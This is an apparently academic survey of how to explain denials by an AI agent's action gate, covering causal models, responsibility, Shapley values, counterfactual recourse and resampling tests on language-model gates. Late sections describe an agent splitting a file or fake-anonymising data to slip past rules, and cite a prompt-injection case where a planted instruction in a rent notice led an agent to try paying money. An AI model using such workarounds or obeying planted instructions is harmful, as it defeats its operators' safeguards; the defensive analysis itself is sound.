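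Halpern's 2015 version drops (b) and lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. In the auditor's model, holding them fixed makes no difference, because no fact affects another. X must therefore be a minimal set of facts whose change reverses the denial. The causes are the four pairs from the previous section, so each fact is only part of a cause.

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the 2005 version, and he suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. The 2015 version is more informative about a gate. If only Rule 1 had matched, the destination and the data would each have been a cause, and changing either would have prevented the block. The 2005 version lists those two facts as separate causes in both situations, so a reader can't tell whether one change is enough.

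### A gate that stops at the first match

Suppose the company replaces its gate with a first-match one. Rule 1 denies the auditor's file, and the gate never evaluates Rule 2.

Philosophers call this preemption, and their standard example has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The but-for test fails, since the bottle would have broken without Suzy, yet nearly everyone says that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. To capture the difference, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. For the gate we can add variables for which rule fires:

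Rule 1 fires = outside AND personal

Rule 2 fires = Rule 1 does not fire AND over 1,000 rows AND unsigned

Denied = Rule 1 fires OR Rule 2 fires

In the actual case, Rule 1 fired and Rule 2 did not. Under the 2015 version, we can hold "Rule 2 fires" at false. If we then anonymise the data, neither rule fires and the model returns no denial, so the personal data is now a cause by itself, and so is the outside destination. The row count and the missing signature are no longer parts of a cause. They have no effect while Rule 1 fires, and adding either to the data or the destination would violate the minimality condition. The 2005 version gives the same results here.

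The new gate leaves the requester no better off, because it makes the same decision as the old one on all 16 possible requests. The same four pairs of changes get the file allowed, and anonymising the data alone still fails. The claim that the personal data caused the denial was correct, but it relied on a contingency in which Rule 2 does not fire on a large unsigned file, which no resubmission can bring about.

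Naming a cause and giving recourse are therefore different tasks. A cause is part of how the gate reached one decision, and an operator needs that history to check whether the gate ran its rules in the intended order. Recourse depends on how the gate would handle a different request, including how it would apply any rules it didn't reach this time.

### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, make causation a matter of degree. A fact's degree of responsibility is

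1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on that fact. A fact that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1, because switching it alone would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

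Each of the four facts about the auditor's file has responsibility 1/2 under the original gate, because one other fact has to change first. For yes-or-no facts like these, k + 1 is the number of changes in the smallest repair that includes the fact. An operator who sees 1/2 knows that one other fact must change too, but not which one.

Low degrees of responsibility also indicate redundancy. Chockler and Halpern propose using responsibility to measure fault tolerance, because a system is fragile if a single component has responsibility 1 for its working. Likewise, an operator may prefer that no single fact about a dangerous request has responsibility 1 for the block, because an attacker would then have to change several facts to get the request through.

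At the first-match gate, the data and the destination each have responsibility 1, because the contingency freezes Rule 2 at its actual value and changes nothing. Chockler and Halpern point out that such a contingency can be unreasonable. In the bottle example, it requires Billy's perfectly accurate throw to miss. If we rule out contingencies that contradict how the system works, Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2. The data and the destination also fall to 1/2 each, which is closer to what the requester needs to know.

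Blame depends on what someone knew beforehand. Chockler and Halpern define it as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible. Suppose an employee tells the agent to include personal data and thinks the auditor's address is equally likely to count as inside or outside. If it is outside, the data has responsibility 1/2 for the denial. If it is inside, only Rule 2 applies and, by the 2005 conditions, the data has responsibility 0. The employee's blame for including the data is the average, 1/4. If the company thinks the employee should have looked up the address, it can calculate blame as if the employee had known it was outside, and the figure rises to 1/2. Neither measure depends on intentions, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as measures of moral fault.

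### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a denial, we start from a request in which all four facts have their alternative values, which the gate allows. We then restore the actual values one at a time, in random order, and give the credit to the fact whose restoration turns the decision into a denial. A fact's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders:

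φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, the sum runs over every set S of facts other than i, and v(S) is 1 if the gate denies the request when only the facts in S have their actual values. Adding the personal data causes the denial if the destination has already been added and Rule 2 isn't yet complete. This happens in 6 of the 24 orders in which the four facts can be added, so the personal data's value is 1/4. The other three facts have equivalent roles in the equation, so their values are also 1/4.

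| | Gate that checks both rules | Gate that stops at the first match |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | none | none |
| Causes, 2005 version | each of the four facts | data; destination |
| Causes, 2015 version | the four pairs | data; destination |
| Responsibility | 1/2 for each fact | 1 for data and destination, 0 for the others |
| Shapley value | 1/4 for each fact | 1/4 for each fact |
| Changes that get the file allowed | the four pairs | the four pairs |

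Shapley values depend only on the decisions, so they are the same for both gates. They always add up to 1 in a case like this, which makes them convenient for comparing facts, but an operator can't work out a repair from them. Suppose the file has to go to the auditor, so the destination is fixed. The data then gets 2/3, and the row count and the missing signature get 1/6 each. The data gets the highest value because both remaining repairs include it, but anonymising the data alone would leave the file blocked.

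### Why importance weights do not explain a decision

Importance weights are numbers that describe how much each input contributed to a result. Shapley values are one kind, and the popular method SHAP estimates them for the predictions of machine-learning models. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights are a poor way to explain a system's decisions.

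They argue, in part, that a prediction is different from a decision. A lender may predict that an applicant has a high chance of default and still grant the loan if the interest rate is high enough. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the prediction without affecting the decision, and a feature with a small weight can change the decision.

They also argue that even weights computed for the decision itself are insufficient. If the two most important features in a refused loan are income and loan amount, the applicant still doesn't know whether changing one would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still not be enough.

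The combined score of Kaptein and colleagues shows the same problem in a gate. In the earlier example, five scores of 0.2 together crossed the blocking threshold of 0.5. Each policy contributes an equal share of the total, about 0.13, but these shares don't show how many scores must be set to 0 to unblock the action. Setting one to 0 leaves the total at 0.59, which still blocks the action, while setting any two to 0 lowers it to 0.49 and the action goes through.

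Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose explaining a decision with a minimal set of inputs that, if changed, would change the decision. This is the contrastive explanation described in the previous section. In their method, changing an input usually means removing evidence. If a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, they replace the foreign location with the cardholder's home country and see whether the flag disappears. This works well for prohibitions, where something in the request triggers the block, but less well for default deny, where the gate blocks a request because evidence is missing and the explanation has to include what to add.

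To test the argument, they compared their method with SHAP in three small examples and three business case studies with real data. They report that some features with large weights did not affect the decision, while some with small weights did. They chose the cases to illustrate when the two methods disagree, so the results do not show how often weights would mislead an operator. None of the cases was an agent's gate, but the logical point still applies, because the auditor's file needs two changes and a list of four weights would not show that.

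### Which variables, and what counts as normal

The causes of the block differed between the first-match gate and the original gate because their models had different variables. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a model. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the situation better.

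A gate's code settles some of these disputes. If the code stops after Rule 1, a model in which both rules fire is wrong. In other cases, more than one model fits the code. Suppose the original gate records whether Rule 1 alone, Rule 2 alone or both rules led to a denial, and we add a variable for each possibility. We can then freeze "Rule 1 alone" and "Rule 2 alone" at false. Anonymising the data makes "both" false as well, and the model returns no denial, so even under the 2015 version each fact is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result for a forest fire with the same structure, because including such variables implies that we care how the fire came about, and without the lightning it would have come about differently. An operator auditing the log may care about that difference, but a requester won't.

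Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables can take. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 version, the second company is a cause only if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Under the 2015 version, it is not a cause in either case. The same question would arise for a gate that adds up risk points and blocks requests whose total exceeds a limit.

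Halpern and Hitchcock argue that variables and equations are not enough to identify causes. In one of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and the equation for this has the same form as one for a fire that starts if there is lightning or a match. Most people call the lightning a cause of the fire but deny that the antidote was a cause of the survival, so something other than the equations must explain the difference. The same problem arises when an operator asks whether a filter for card numbers prevented a leak on a day when no message contained a card number.

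Their solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are and prefer causes that make a difference in more normal ones. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) uses the ranking to grade the causes of a single event. For the auditor's file, suppose signatures are routine at the company and files of 5,000 rows are as common as small ones. Situations with a signature are then more normal, so the missing signature ranks above the row count as a cause.

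The ranking also helps explain why people disagree about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while the neighbour fails to water them. Some philosophers count the neighbour's omission as a cause and others do not, although they agree on what would have happened if the neighbour had watered the flowers. A missing signature is also an omission, and whether people call it the cause of a block may depend on whose job they think it was to sign.

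Critics object to relying on normality in this way. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, disputes the arguments that causal models need a ranking of what is normal. According to a review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality* for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, his discussion of normality compromises the basic idea that changing the cause would change the effect while certain other things stay the same. Gates also present a practical problem, because the policy doesn't contain such a ranking. Someone would have to supply one, and two operators with different rankings would report different main causes for the same denial. It would be reasonable to use a ranking to choose which fact an explanation mentions first, but the ranking doesn't affect which changes would unblock the action.

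### Building the causal model from the decision structure

Someone also has to write the model down. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) automates this step for robots. A behaviour tree is a common way to program a robot's decisions. Its leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and its inner nodes determine which leaves run. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback node runs its children until one succeeds, much as a first-match gate checks its rules until one matches. A node the robot never reached, the counterpart of Rule 2 in the first-match example, has the status "invalid".

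Their software saves snapshots of the tree and the robot's situation as the robot works. One algorithm builds a causal model from the tree's structure and a description of how each leaf relates to the robot's situation. Another answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" by searching for interventions that would have led to B. In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task instead of repeating the sequence for the user. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower.

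Earlier methods for behaviour trees mostly explained an action by identifying the part of the tree it belonged to, and could not explain why the robot had not done something else. Love and colleagues report that, in simulated tests, their method gave correct explanations in real time and was faster and more accurate than asking a language model to explain the tree. They did not test it on gates, but a written policy has a similar structure, with conditions, an order and a rule for combining results. An operator would still have to supply knowledge that isn't in the policy, such as that anonymising a file can also shrink it.

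Their definition of an explanation would also avoid the mistake in the first-match example, because each counterfactual has to bring about the foil and the method recomputes everything that depends on the changed fact. For the auditor's file, the answer "because the data was personal" would therefore be incomplete.

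## Finding a change that would get the action allowed

Any of the four pairs of changes would unblock the auditor's file, but some changes are much easier than others, and the requester would like the easiest. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed having a program search for the case that is most like the real one and gets the desired outcome. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that an income of £30,000 was too low and that £45,000 would have been enough. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most research still defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input with a different outcome.

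### The nearest allowed request

Wachter and colleagues search for an alternative x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the alternative, f(x′) is the model's output for the alternative, and y′ is the output we want. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is small, the search stays close to x and misses the target, so the method keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution. The different solutions it finds can serve as alternative pieces of advice.

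For a gate with written rules, we can write "allow" as 0 and "deny" as 1, with 0 as the target. The first term is then zero for every allowed request and λ for every denied one. A large enough λ rules out every denied request, which leaves us to find the allowed request with the smallest d(x, x′). The advice therefore depends on how we measure distance.

Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

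where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact k, a measure of how much that fact usually varies in the data. A change of a given size counts for less if the fact varies a lot. Adding absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours solutions that change only a few facts.

They show how much the choice matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. For one student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have produced an average one:

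| Distance measure | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is useless, since no student has a grade average of 8.4. The other two are possible, but we can't tell from the network which measure to use.

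Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to taking the scale from the data. An extra year in a job might equal an extra $5,000 of income on a scale taken from one lender's records, and $10,000 on a scale taken from a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale would reflect how hard the changes are for that applicant. Barocas and colleagues think it is more sensible to measure how much money, effort or time a change takes. This varies from person to person, so whoever sets the measure has to decide whose effort to count and how much weight to give it.

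The MAD formula also fails on many of a gate's facts. If more than half of past requests were unsigned, the median absolute deviation of the approval is zero and the formula divides by zero. Counting changed facts instead would leave the four pairs for the auditor's file tied, because each pair changes two facts.

### Facts that are hard or impossible to change

Race in the law-school data could take only the values 0 and 1, but the search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race set to each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Most of the facts a gate uses are also discrete, so a program can try their permitted values directly.

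After the fix, the advice for both black students among the five examples included being white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but no student can act on it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, sort facts by what a person can do about them:

- An *immutable* fact, such as race, cannot change.
- A *mutable but non-actionable* fact, such as a credit score, changes only when something else does.
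- An *actionable* fact, such as a bank balance, is one the person can change directly.

The facts that a gate checks fall into the same groups. The country where the company collected the data is immutable. A sensitivity label assigned by a scanner is non-actionable if nobody can edit it by hand, but it may change when someone anonymises the file. The row count is actionable, and the agent can often change it without help. Only a manager can provide a signature, and only an administrator can change the agent's registration, so how hard a change is depends on who has to make it.

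### Searching a policy tree with EXTree

*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) includes such costs in a search designed for access-control systems whose rules test attributes of the user, the resource and the environment. It was tested on access requests in general, not on agents' tool calls.

EXTree first arranges the policy as a tree. Each internal node tests one attribute, each branch is a value of that attribute, and each leaf allows the request. The policy contains only permits, so a request is denied by default if it reaches a node with no matching branch. That node is called the deny node.

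In their example, the policy gives access to admins, to interns with medium clearance, and to HR managers with low clearance. An HR manager with medium clearance asks for access. If the tree tests role, department and clearance in that order, the request follows the branches for "manager" and "HR" and stops at the clearance test, where the only branch is "low".

The search for advice starts at the deny node. Moving up the tree is free because it only drops a condition. Moving down a branch costs nothing if the request already has that value, and otherwise adds the cost of changing the attribute. In the example, training costs 20, department 50, clearance 70 and role 80. Two limits keep the search small: it may go at most three steps from the deny node and change at most two attributes. Chowdary and Sural compare four strategies:

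| Strategy | What it explores first | When it stops | Advice to the manager | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | one path as far as it goes | at the first allowed request | change clearance to low | 70 |
| Depth-best | one path as far as it goes | after all paths within the limits | change clearance to low | 70 |
| Change-first | the cheapest changes so far | at the first allowed request | move from HR to Finance | 50 |
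| Change-best | the cheapest changes so far | after all paths within the limits | move from HR to Finance | 50 |

The advice to move to Finance relies on a branch that appears in the paper's drawing of the tree but not in its list of rules. Under the listed rules, a manager in Finance would also be denied, and lowering the clearance would be the change with the lowest cost. A real manager would not welcome either suggestion, partly because the example gives each attribute a single cost, so losing a clearance has the same cost as gaining one. Chowdary and Sural's definition of cost is more flexible, since it depends on both the old value and the new one.

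They tested the strategies on two synthetic policies, with 1,000 and 2,000 rules, and on a healthcare policy with six. These are the averages per denial for the 2,000-rule policy, with the attributes that are most costly to change placed near the top of the tree:

| Strategy | Cost | Attributes changed | Nodes examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 322.5 | 6.6 | 521 | 2.0 ms |
| Depth-best | 213.6 | 4.0 | 6,961 | 22.9 ms |
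| Change-first | 213.6 | 4.0 | 461 | 2.4 ms |
| Change-best | 213.6 | 4.0 | 6,961 | 29.6 ms |

Change-first found changes as small as those found by the exhaustive change-best search in every reported comparison. We should expect this, because change-first always extends the smallest change found so far, so the first allowed request it reaches also needs the smallest change of any it can reach.

The search can only find the best change within one particular tree, so its results depend on how that tree is arranged. On the 1,000-rule policy, it found a change for 95% of denials when high-cost attributes came first and 93% when low-cost ones did. It found none when the tree was arranged by entropy, a standard method that puts the attributes that best separate the outcomes near the top. On the healthcare policy, advice from the high-cost-first tree cost 88.6 on average, even with an exhaustive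 search, compared with 75.5 for the same denials with the low-cost-first tree.

EXTree is fast enough to run after every denial, but it is less clear whether people can use its advice. Chowdary and Sural did not test the advice on people. They designed EXTree for requests that were almost allowed, yet its advice averaged four changes on the larger policy, which is a lot for anyone to make. On the healthcare policy, the average with change-first was 1.4 or lower.

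The EXTree paper also leaves prohibitions to future work, so EXTree can't take the auditor's policy as written. We can rewrite the policy as permits, one for each combination that satisfies both rules: inside and 500 rows, inside and signed, anonymised and 500 rows, or anonymised and signed. This is manageable for two prohibitions, but the number of permits grows as quickly as the number of minimal repairs. For a large policy, a solver that finds the smallest change under the original rules would be better.

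### The cheapest change for the auditor's file

Suppose the company estimates these costs:

| Change | Who makes it | Staff time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to an inside address | the agent | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Anonymise the data | a data engineer | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cut to 500 rows | an analyst, who picks a sample | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Get a signature | a manager | 10 minutes | 1 working day |

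Using an inside address and getting a signature would take the least staff time, 11 minutes, but that pair is ruled out because it changes the destination, which is a goal feature. Of the two remaining pairs, anonymising the data and getting a signature takes 70 minutes, and anonymising the data and cutting the rows takes 105. The company should therefore advise the requester to anonymise the file and have it signed.

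A requester who needs to send the file this afternoon would choose the other pair, which takes under two hours, because the signature takes a day to arrive. Each answer is correct by its own measure, so it would help to give the requester both options with the expected wait for each. The sums are also right only if each change leaves the other facts the same, which is often untrue.

### Changing a fact and acting in the world

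Karimi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation gives people a target, but not the actions that would reach it. In their example, a lender grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise would then also add $3,000 to the balance, which is exactly enough to get the loan. The applicant ends up further from the starting point, because two facts have changed, but by the paper's measure getting the raise takes about half as much effort as increasing the balance directly.

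Their method therefore searches over actions, modelled as interventions in a structural causal model:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x*) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the decision and x* is the case that results when a person in situation x takes the actions A. To calculate x*, we work out the background conditions from the actual facts, apply the interventions, and recompute everything that depends on them. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the facts that differ in the nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those facts don't affect any others. They also prove that, if the causal model is right, the intervention that takes the least effort never takes more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual.

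Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset, for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Following the advice from nearest counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. A 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under that method. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. These figures don't show whether the causal model was right, because the researchers used it both to find the actions and to predict their results.

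The difference matters for a gate whenever a requester has to go through other people. Under the gate's equation, a signature alone does not unblock the auditor's file. But if the requester asks the clerk who always removes the names before signing, that one action satisfies both rules. The equation describes only how the gate responds to the facts, so we also need a causal model of the organisation to predict the effect of asking the clerk.

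An action can also undo an earlier one. Suppose a signature covers only one version of a file. If a requester gets the signature and then anonymises the data, the new version is unsigned and Rule 2 blocks it. The advice "anonymise the file and get a signature" correctly describes an allowed request, but it works only if the requester follows that order.

Barocas and colleagues had made the broader criticism that such explanations assume a person can change the facts mentioned while everything else stays the same. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, but tells an applicant only to earn more. The applicant doesn't know that length of employment matters and takes a better-paid job, which resets it, so the lender refuses again. A smaller raise at the old job would have been enough, because the length of employment would have kept growing. A requester could make the same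 kind of mistake by anonymising a file with a tool that saves the result in a location the gate treats as untrusted.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats facts as independent, and defended it partly on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. They added that counterfactuals can help people check their records for errors. If the gate has an out-of-date label for the auditor's file, someone can correct the label without affecting anything else, so independence is a reasonable assumption there.

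Karimi and colleagues answer part of the criticism by including the effects of one fact on another. They leave actions that change several facts directly, such as taking a new job, to later work. Their method also needs a good causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model. It also cites a method that uses a graph of which facts affect which to find changes that are likely to work. An operator is better placed than a lender to build a good model because the company wrote many of the procedures involved, though the clerk's habit is probably not in any manual.

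An operator can avoid some of this modelling by having someone change a copy of the file and submitting it to the gate for a decision before sending anything. Even running proposed changes through the rules would catch many mistakes. Arunkumar V prompted three small language models to tell people exactly what to change, then applied the proposed changes. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations got the request allowed.

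Barocas and colleagues also describe an "autonomy paradox", which better causal models would make worse. To give advice that suits a particular person, a lender would have to know about their health, family and plans, but collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy that the advice is meant to support. The problem is milder for a gate, because most of what an operator needs to know concerns work, such as deadlines and who can sign. Letting requesters choose from several options reduces the problem further but reveals more of the policy.

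### Denials with no available change

Sometimes the goal features and the immutable facts alone force the denial, as when the auditor needs the personal data itself. Arunkumar V found this in 15% of the denials with several goal-fixed reasons under Cedar's document-sharing policy, a much smaller share than under the benefit rules.

A search can miss a change that exists. EXTree returns no advice when no change would work, but also when the limits are too tight or the only workable change depends on a hidden attribute. The tree arranged by entropy also missed changes that other trees found. The sufficiency test from formal logic gives a definite answer. If the goal features and the immutable facts are together sufficient for the denial, no available change can help.

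If no change would get the action allowed, the explanation should tell the requester that and identify the facts responsible. For the auditor's file, it could read: "No change to this request will get it allowed, because it sends personal data to an outside address." The requester can then stop trying, or ask whoever owns the rule to reconsider it. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice limited to easy changes can hide the influence of something like race and leave people believing they controlled the outcome. An operator checking whether a rule is fair therefore needs to see the facts the requester can't change that contributed to the denial, even when another change would get the action allowed.

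### Changes that satisfy a rule but not its purpose

The easiest change may be one the company would not want. If the gate checks each call separately, an agent could get past Rule 2 by splitting the auditor's file into ten small ones. Someone could also delete the names and label the data "anonymised" but leave in the birth dates and postcodes, which might still identify people. This risk is greater when the refusal goes straight back to the agent, which may try the suggested change before a person has seen it.

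*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which reverses the decision, from improvement, which changes the condition the decision is about. Their example is a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops may hide the symptoms and get an infected visitor admitted without making the visitor less infectious, whereas vaccination can lower the risk of having Covid. König and colleagues recommend the action that takes the least effort among those whose probability of improvement is above a chosen level. They argue that if the hospital guaranteed entry to anyone who followed advice to take cough drops, it would commit itself to wrong decisions.

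Bad advice can also stop working once enough people follow it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that retrains its scoring system after applicants have acted on its recommendations. If applicants raise their scores by opening dummy credit card accounts, the scores predict repayment less well, and the retrained system may no longer reward those accounts. Avasarala and colleagues look for a scoring system that stays the same when it is retrained on the behaviour it has encouraged. They report that taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the system on semi-synthetic and real credit data. A gate's written rules aren't retrained automatically, but an operator who notices the ten small files will probably tighten Rule 2.

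An operator can exclude known workarounds from the search by giving them a prohibitively large penalty. Describing an action instead of a value also helps, for example "ask the data team to anonymise the file" instead of "set the data to anonymised". The operator can do this without hiding the reason for the denial. König and colleagues distinguish explanations that help people contest a decision, which have to reflect how the system decided, from recommendations, which can be more selective. The system can tell the requester that the row count contributed to the block without suggesting that the agent split the file.

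## Explaining a block made by a classifier or a language model

Suppose the company replaces its written rules with a language model that reads the proposed tool call and the agent's recent history, then answers "allow" or "deny". That history includes a web page about how the auditor accepts deliveries, which the agent retrieved while preparing the auditor's file. The model denies the file, and the operator suspects that something on the page caused the denial.

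If the denial had come from written rules, the operator could have used a solver to find every reason for it. A model that reads free text has no fixed list of facts, and its billions of parameters are far too many for the solvers described earlier. Many operators also reach the model only through a provider's interface, which returns the model's answers but not its calculations.

A trained classifier usually gives the same answer to the same input, so one run is enough to show what a change to the input would have done. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a gate built on one may allow a file it denied earlier. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, saw occasional differences between runs even with the randomness set to zero and the random seeds fixed. They attribute these mainly to providers sending requests to different back-end configurations. The operator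 therefore has to estimate how likely the gate is to deny a call.

### Running the gate again without the page

The operator keeps the tool call and the rest of the history as they were, then runs the gate 50 times with the page and 50 times without it. Suppose the gate denies the call in 41 of the runs with the page (82%) and in 12 of the runs without it (24%). The estimated effect of the page is 0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58, with a standard error of

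√(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.081

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.42 to 0.74. The page clearly affects the gate's decision, but the gate still denies the call about a quarter of the time when the page is removed.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent of each other.
- The gate is the same version that made the original decision.
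- Taking out the page changes nothing else that the gate reads.
- The operator decides which runs include the page, so its presence isn't linked to anything else about the request.

The last assumption would fail if the operator used old logs instead, because agents might retrieve web pages mostly during unusual tasks that the gate denies more often anyway.

Even with the page in place, 18% of runs allowed the call. If attempts are independent, an agent that submits the unchanged call five times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of getting it allowed at least once. So an operator who changes something, resubmits once and sees the call go through has learned very little about whether the change helped.

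### The probability that the page was necessary

The effect of 0.58 describes all runs of the gate, but explaining a denial requires a probability for only the runs that ended in one. This is the probability of necessity, the chance that the gate would have allowed the call without the page, given that it denied the call with the page present. Tian and Pearl (2000) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* how far experimental results can narrow down this probability.

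Imagine that each run has two answers, one with the page and one without, although we only ever see one of them. The experiment gives the totals in this table for 100 such runs, but not how the answers pair up:

| | Denied without the page | Allowed without the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied with the page | 6 to 24 | 58 to 76 | 82 |
| Allowed with the page | 0 to 18 | 0 to 18 | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

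At most 24 of the 82 denied runs would have ended in denial anyway, which leaves at least 58 in which the page was necessary. At the other extreme, all 18 runs that the gate allowed with the page are ones it would have denied without it. Only 6 of the 82 would then have ended in denial anyway, and the page was necessary in the other 76. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 58/82 and 76/82, or 0.71 and 0.93. In general, if p₁ is the denial rate with the page and p₀ the rate without it,

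max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

More runs would not close this gap, because each run shows the gate's answer with the page or without it, but not both. Assuming that the page never makes the gate more lenient would close it. Under that assumption, no run is allowed with the page and denied without it, so the probability is exactly 0.71. The assumption is plausible for a page full of suspicious instructions, but less so for one that also confirms the auditor's address.

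These bounds treat 82% and 24% as exact. With only 50 runs of each kind, the lower bound of 71% has a 95% interval from about 51% to 82%. The results therefore support saying that the page was probably necessary, but not that it was necessary in at least 71% of cases.

### Asking about one past run

The requester may care only about the run that denied this file. To explain the verdict in that run, the operator needs to keep its random draw, change the page, and work out the verdict again. In a structural causal model, the draw is an exogenous variable, so the operator also needs an equation for how the draw and the text together produce a verdict.

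Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed one in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, which they applied to medical treatment decisions. Their model gives each possible outcome a score,

log(probability of the outcome) + random noise

where the noise for each outcome comes from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly, and it also specifies what stays the same when we change the input. We infer what noise could have produced the observed denial, keep that noise, put in the probabilities for the input without the page, and see which outcome now scores highest.

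For the auditor's file, this gives a 0.71 probability that the gate would have allowed the call without the page. This is the lower bound because, with two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model implies that the page never makes the gate more lenient. If we assumed instead that removing the page led to an independent draw, the probability would be 0.76. Both models fit the 100 test runs equally well, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

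The Gumbel-max model is more useful when there are three outcomes. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that one outcome can change to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. Suppose the probabilities of denial, review and approval are 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06 with the page, and 0.24, 0.03 and 0.73 without it. Removing the page multiplies the chance of denial by 0.29 and the chance of review by 0.25, so review becomes less likely relative to denial. Without the page, a denied run could therefore have ended in approval but not in review.

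An operator who runs the model in-house could record the random numbers used for each decision, then rerun the decision with the same numbers and the page removed. This would give a definite answer, but the answer would depend on how the software turns random numbers into words. Another program with the same output probabilities could give a different answer for the same run.

### Edits that change more than intended

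Deleting a page can leave the gate with an input unlike those it normally receives. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *MELON*. They deleted the user's instructions from an agent's history to see what it would do with the retrieved text alone, but the model could treat the earlier tool outputs as examples to imitate and make plausible but arbitrary calls. They therefore replaced the instructions with a neutral request to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. In their tests, 2.70% of one type of attack got past a defence that only deleted the instructions, while 0.95% got past the version with the neutral request.

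Deleting a page can also leave some of its influence in place. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar et al., 2026) describes an agent that read a landlord's rent notice containing a planted instruction to send money. The agent wrote in its notes that the payment was necessary, and it still tried to pay after the researchers removed the instruction. The same could happen in the auditor's case. If the agent has summarised the web page, the gate still reads the summary after the operator deletes the page, so the experiment understates the page's effect.

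Rewriting usually gives a cleaner comparison than deleting. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ask a second language model to change one concept in a question, such as a job candidate's age, and keep everything else the same. They also make versions that don't reveal the concept's value. They assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, which is often doubtful for a file transfer. If an operator changes a file's label from "personal" to "anonymised" but leaves a "date of birth" column, the gate may deny the file because of the contradiction.

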